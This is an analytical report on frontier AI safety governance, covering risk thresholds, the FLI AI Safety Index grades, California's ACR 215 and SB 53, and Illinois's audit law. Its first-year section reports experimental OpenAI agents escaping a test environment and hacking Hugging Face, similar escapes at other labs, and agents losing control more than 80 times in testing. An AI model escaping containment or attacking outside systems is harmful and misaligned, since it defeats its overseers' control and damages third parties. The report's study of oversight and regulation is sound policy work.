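- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- models that act autonomously
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic output
- discrimination
- social and economic disruption

It also recommends margins of safety, and deliberation among a wide range of groups before anyone sets a threshold. Its list of risks is much longer than the companies', whose thresholds mostly covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Some of the added risks look hard to handle in the same way, because a developer can test before release whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but economic disruption depends on how millions of people use the model afterwards.

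A regulator would also need more than a threshold on what a model can do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "risk tolerance", preferably a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. When severity is hard to quantify, it proposes describing a scenario and limiting its probability. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then chooses something it can measure, such as the model's success at hacking tasks, and works out how strong its safeguards must be once the model reaches a given score. A lower tolerance or a higher score requires stronger safeguards.

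Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration does so for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance, and they wanted companies to do so while there was no regulator to do it. The comparison with aviation is limited because regulators can check aircraft against a long record of flights, while estimates of how often AI will cause a rare catastrophe have to rest largely on expert judgement.

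### The FLI AI Safety Index

FLI's AI Safety Index is a less formal outside check. FLI collects evidence about each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of experts grades the companies from A to F. Newman was one of seven volunteer panellists for the first edition in December 2024, along with Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. They assessed six companies on 42 indicators. Headlines collected by FLI reported mostly Ds and Fs, with a best grade of C. The panel judged that no company had adequate plans for keeping very advanced AI under human control, and called for outsiders to check whether companies followed their safety frameworks.

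Newman served on the panel again in 2025 but not for the July 2026 edition. Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell did, along with Sharon Li, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. The 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The panellists graded each company in six areas, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute publishes the average grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

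Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which took the bottom four places, did not answer the questionnaire. They may well be less careful than the others, but the Index cannot show whether their low grades reflect carelessness or a lack of disclosure. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

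Axios also pointed out that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Newman's ties were closer, since FLI had employed her and helped fund the AI Policy Hub she co-directed. It makes sense to read the grades as the informed opinion of people worried about AI.

### Will a company enforce a limit against itself?

A threshold is only useful if the company acts on it, and the company has commercial reasons not to. By the time the final test results come back, it has paid for the training and may have announced a launch date. If it stops alone, a less careful competitor may take its customers.

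The July 2026 Index supports this objection. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Anyone can check this finding by comparing a company's old policy with its new one, so it depends less on the panel's outlook than the grades do. The panel also found weaknesses in the companies' decision-making, since OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group and it was unclear which Google DeepMind body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

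OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is evidence on the other side. In August it paused parts of its work on its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after further safety testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Reaching the threshold therefore led OpenAI to delay and restrict the model, but not to refuse to release it.

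OpenAI also tightened its own handling of the model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends and could block a model before staff began using it.

This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that a company will ignore its own thresholds whenever they are inconvenient. OpenAI assessed the danger before release, as Newman's team wanted, and changed the timing and terms as a result. But the company had said in August that it would eventually release Astra, so the episode does not show that it would ever withhold a finished model.

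OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and chose the response, and it could loosen the threshold for a later model. Nobody can tell from one delay what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it. The weaker version of the objection, that the public should not have to rely on a company's restraint, therefore still holds.

Barrett, Newman and their colleagues already held this view in 2023, when they wrote that the recent turmoil in OpenAI's leadership had shown how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives' support. They called for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, a law requiring developers to follow them, and regulators with enough power and money to enforce it. Such a law would also reduce the disadvantage of stopping first, because competitors would face the same limit.

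## California, from endorsing principles to requiring disclosure

In 2018 California's legislature only endorsed a list of AI principles. In 2025 the state passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish what they do about safety. The law is more modest than the one Newman and her co-authors had called for. Newman publicly supported both measures, and between them she reviewed a draft of the expert report behind the law. She has little other documented involvement in California policy.

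### The 2018 resolution

Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in April 2018, when Newman was working on AI policy for FLI. The resolution endorsed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

The resolution endorsing the principles passed 10–0 in an Assembly committee, 5–0 in the Senate's judiciary committee and 39–0 on the Senate floor on 30 August, according to Open States, a website that tracks state legislation. It was not binding, which probably made it easy to support. The California Senate Judiciary Committee later described the principles as "aspirational rather than prescriptive". In 2023 another legislator proposed a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer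 Protection's staff analysis of it, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), cites no law or company decision influenced by the first resolution.

In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the vote, Newman said that "new norms are needed for AI that counteract dangerous race dynamics." She meant the pressure on rivals to neglect safety because each fears that the others will get ahead. She thought California's support would help officials and researchers work from shared values, and she encouraged other governments to endorse the principles too. But the resolution gave developers no assurance that their rivals would also hold back, which those worried about falling behind would need.

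Newman reportedly testified before a State Senate committee that month, probably the judiciary committee, which heard ACR 215 on 14 August. The public listing includes no witness names, though, and there seems to be no published record of her testimony.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. He then asked three academics to recommend workable safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025.

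The report's approach is "trust but verify". Companies know more than anyone else about their models, so the state should draw on their expertise, have them publish what they know, and make sure others can check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for employees who report problems and for outside researchers who test models. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful events after release, since even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent all of them.

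Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Bommasani and colleagues see this as a reason to adopt policies that produce evidence rather than to wait. They also warn that early choices about a technology are hard to undo, citing the history of the internet. Newman had made much the same argument about early choices in 2019 and 2020.

Newman was one of 24 reviewers of the March 2025 draft, not an author. The other reviewers included her colleague Brandie Nonnecke and Deirdre Mulligan, the critic of company risk management. The list doesn't show that any particular recommendation came from Newman. The report took no position on any bill.

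### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), the report's three leaders said that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

The full set of duties falls on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties. The largest companies must:

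- publish a safety framework, which sets out their risk thresholds and safeguards, and review it every year
- publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, covering its abilities, intended uses and the results of tests for catastrophic risk
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent
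- refrain from punishing employees who report serious risks or violations of the law

Brookings adds that a framework must show how it fits national and international standards. Documents such as the NIST framework, and perhaps the Berkeley profile based on it, can therefore become part of companies' legal duties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

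Amendments weakened the bill in the legislature. According to a late analysis by the California Legislature, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. They also made risk assessments confidential for models that a company uses only internally. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how few people the final version protects. Wiener originally wanted the state and the public to learn about problems early, and several of these changes make that less likely.

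### Newman's argument for the bill

Newman endorsed SB 53 in a personal capacity in September 2025, while it was awaiting Newsom's signature. In a one-sentence statement included in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, she said that by building on companies' voluntary commitments, the bill would produce "public information that helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner".

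Leading developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety frameworks, but any of them could quietly stop. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can penalise them for breaking their own commitments. Employees, journalists and researchers can then compare what a company does with what it wrote. Competitors face the same duties, so a careful company loses less by being open. Senator Scott Wiener's office also pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version.

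SB 53 does less than Newman had asked for three months earlier, because it leaves companies to set their own risk thresholds and check whether their models have reached them.

Her sentence also describes only part of what the law produces. Frameworks and release reports are public, but incident reports, which are more likely to contain early signs of a threat, are not. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get them through records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised summary once a year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The state government can therefore learn of a danger in time, while an incident in January might stay out of public view until the following winter.

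### Is disclosure enough without audits?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the law binds companies to their own commitments but objects that nobody systematically checks whether they keep them. The state has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, so a company that breaks a commitment in private may never be held accountable.

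Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It scores the law against ten principles for AI governance and concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires proof that safeguards work. The scores partly reflect the choice of principles, but the distinction is a good one, because a framework describes what a company plans to do and someone has to look inside the company to check whether it followed through.

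The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that detailed technical rules would be premature because researchers do not yet agree on how to define dangerous behaviour in a model. Disclosure can give legislators the facts they need to write better rules. This case for starting small depends on the disclosures containing those facts and on legislators acting on them.

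### Should states leave this to Congress?

The other main objection is that the rules should be federal. Meta argued in 2025 that separate state laws would be hard to comply with and would slow innovation, and it wanted federal law to override them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has also opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. But 36 state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, wrote to Congress in November 2025 against a proposal to override state AI laws.

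Complying with several states' laws does add some cost for a company. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so much of the work should overlap. The details differ. For example, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This would be a heavy burden for a small startup, but SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million.

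California has had no comparable federal law to yield to, although a single national law would be simpler and, in principle, makes more sense for a technology that crosses state borders. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were beginning to adopt the White House's self-regulatory scheme in October 2026. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies would be back to voluntary commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that Congress will instead copy SB 53, giving the whole country a law that nobody can verify.

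### The first year

Both sides would probably concede some points if it were clear whether disclosure changes what companies do. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, long enough for some evidence to exist.

Companies began publishing frameworks before SB 53. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. Anthropic set out its plan for complying with SB 53 that month, before any other major developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the US and EU approached. The timing suggests that legal pressure helped, though it came from the EU as well as California.

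The Future of Life Institute also found that the fuller frameworks still had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. SB 53 does little to fix this because each company writes the commitments that the state holds it to.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group thought OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk but released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Outsiders had used a published document to question a release, which is close to what Newman had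 in mind. The dispute also shows how a vague framework protects the company that wrote it.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI made the incident public itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered no duty under California's law, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The state confirmed to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

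The definition of an incident largely explains this. A loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and hacking a database causes neither. Deceptive behaviour by a model can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Missing this threat was a serious failure for a law meant to reveal threats in time. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier, broader bill.

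In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI's request suggests that public knowledge of an incident can change a company's position, though the public did not learn of this one through SB 53.

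Enforcement has so far relied on older laws. Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators. OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

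A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, however, the state learned it by asking during an investigation, after a public scandal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Cuéllar and Nada Madkour among its co-authors, still calls SB 53 a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

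### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further on outside assessment with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, address the complaint about SB 53 most directly, because an auditor with access to a company's records can check whether its conduct matches its framework without waiting for a leak.

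In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place on release day, but would still have had to decide what the framework's ambiguous wording required. Audits also cannot make up for a weak framework, since a company that promises little can pass easily. A yearly audit may come too late for an attack that lasts two and a half days, although it could find poor monitoring before agents exploit it.

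Some evidence on audits may be available before 2028. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. That agreement is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could end the arrangement more easily than it could in Illinois.
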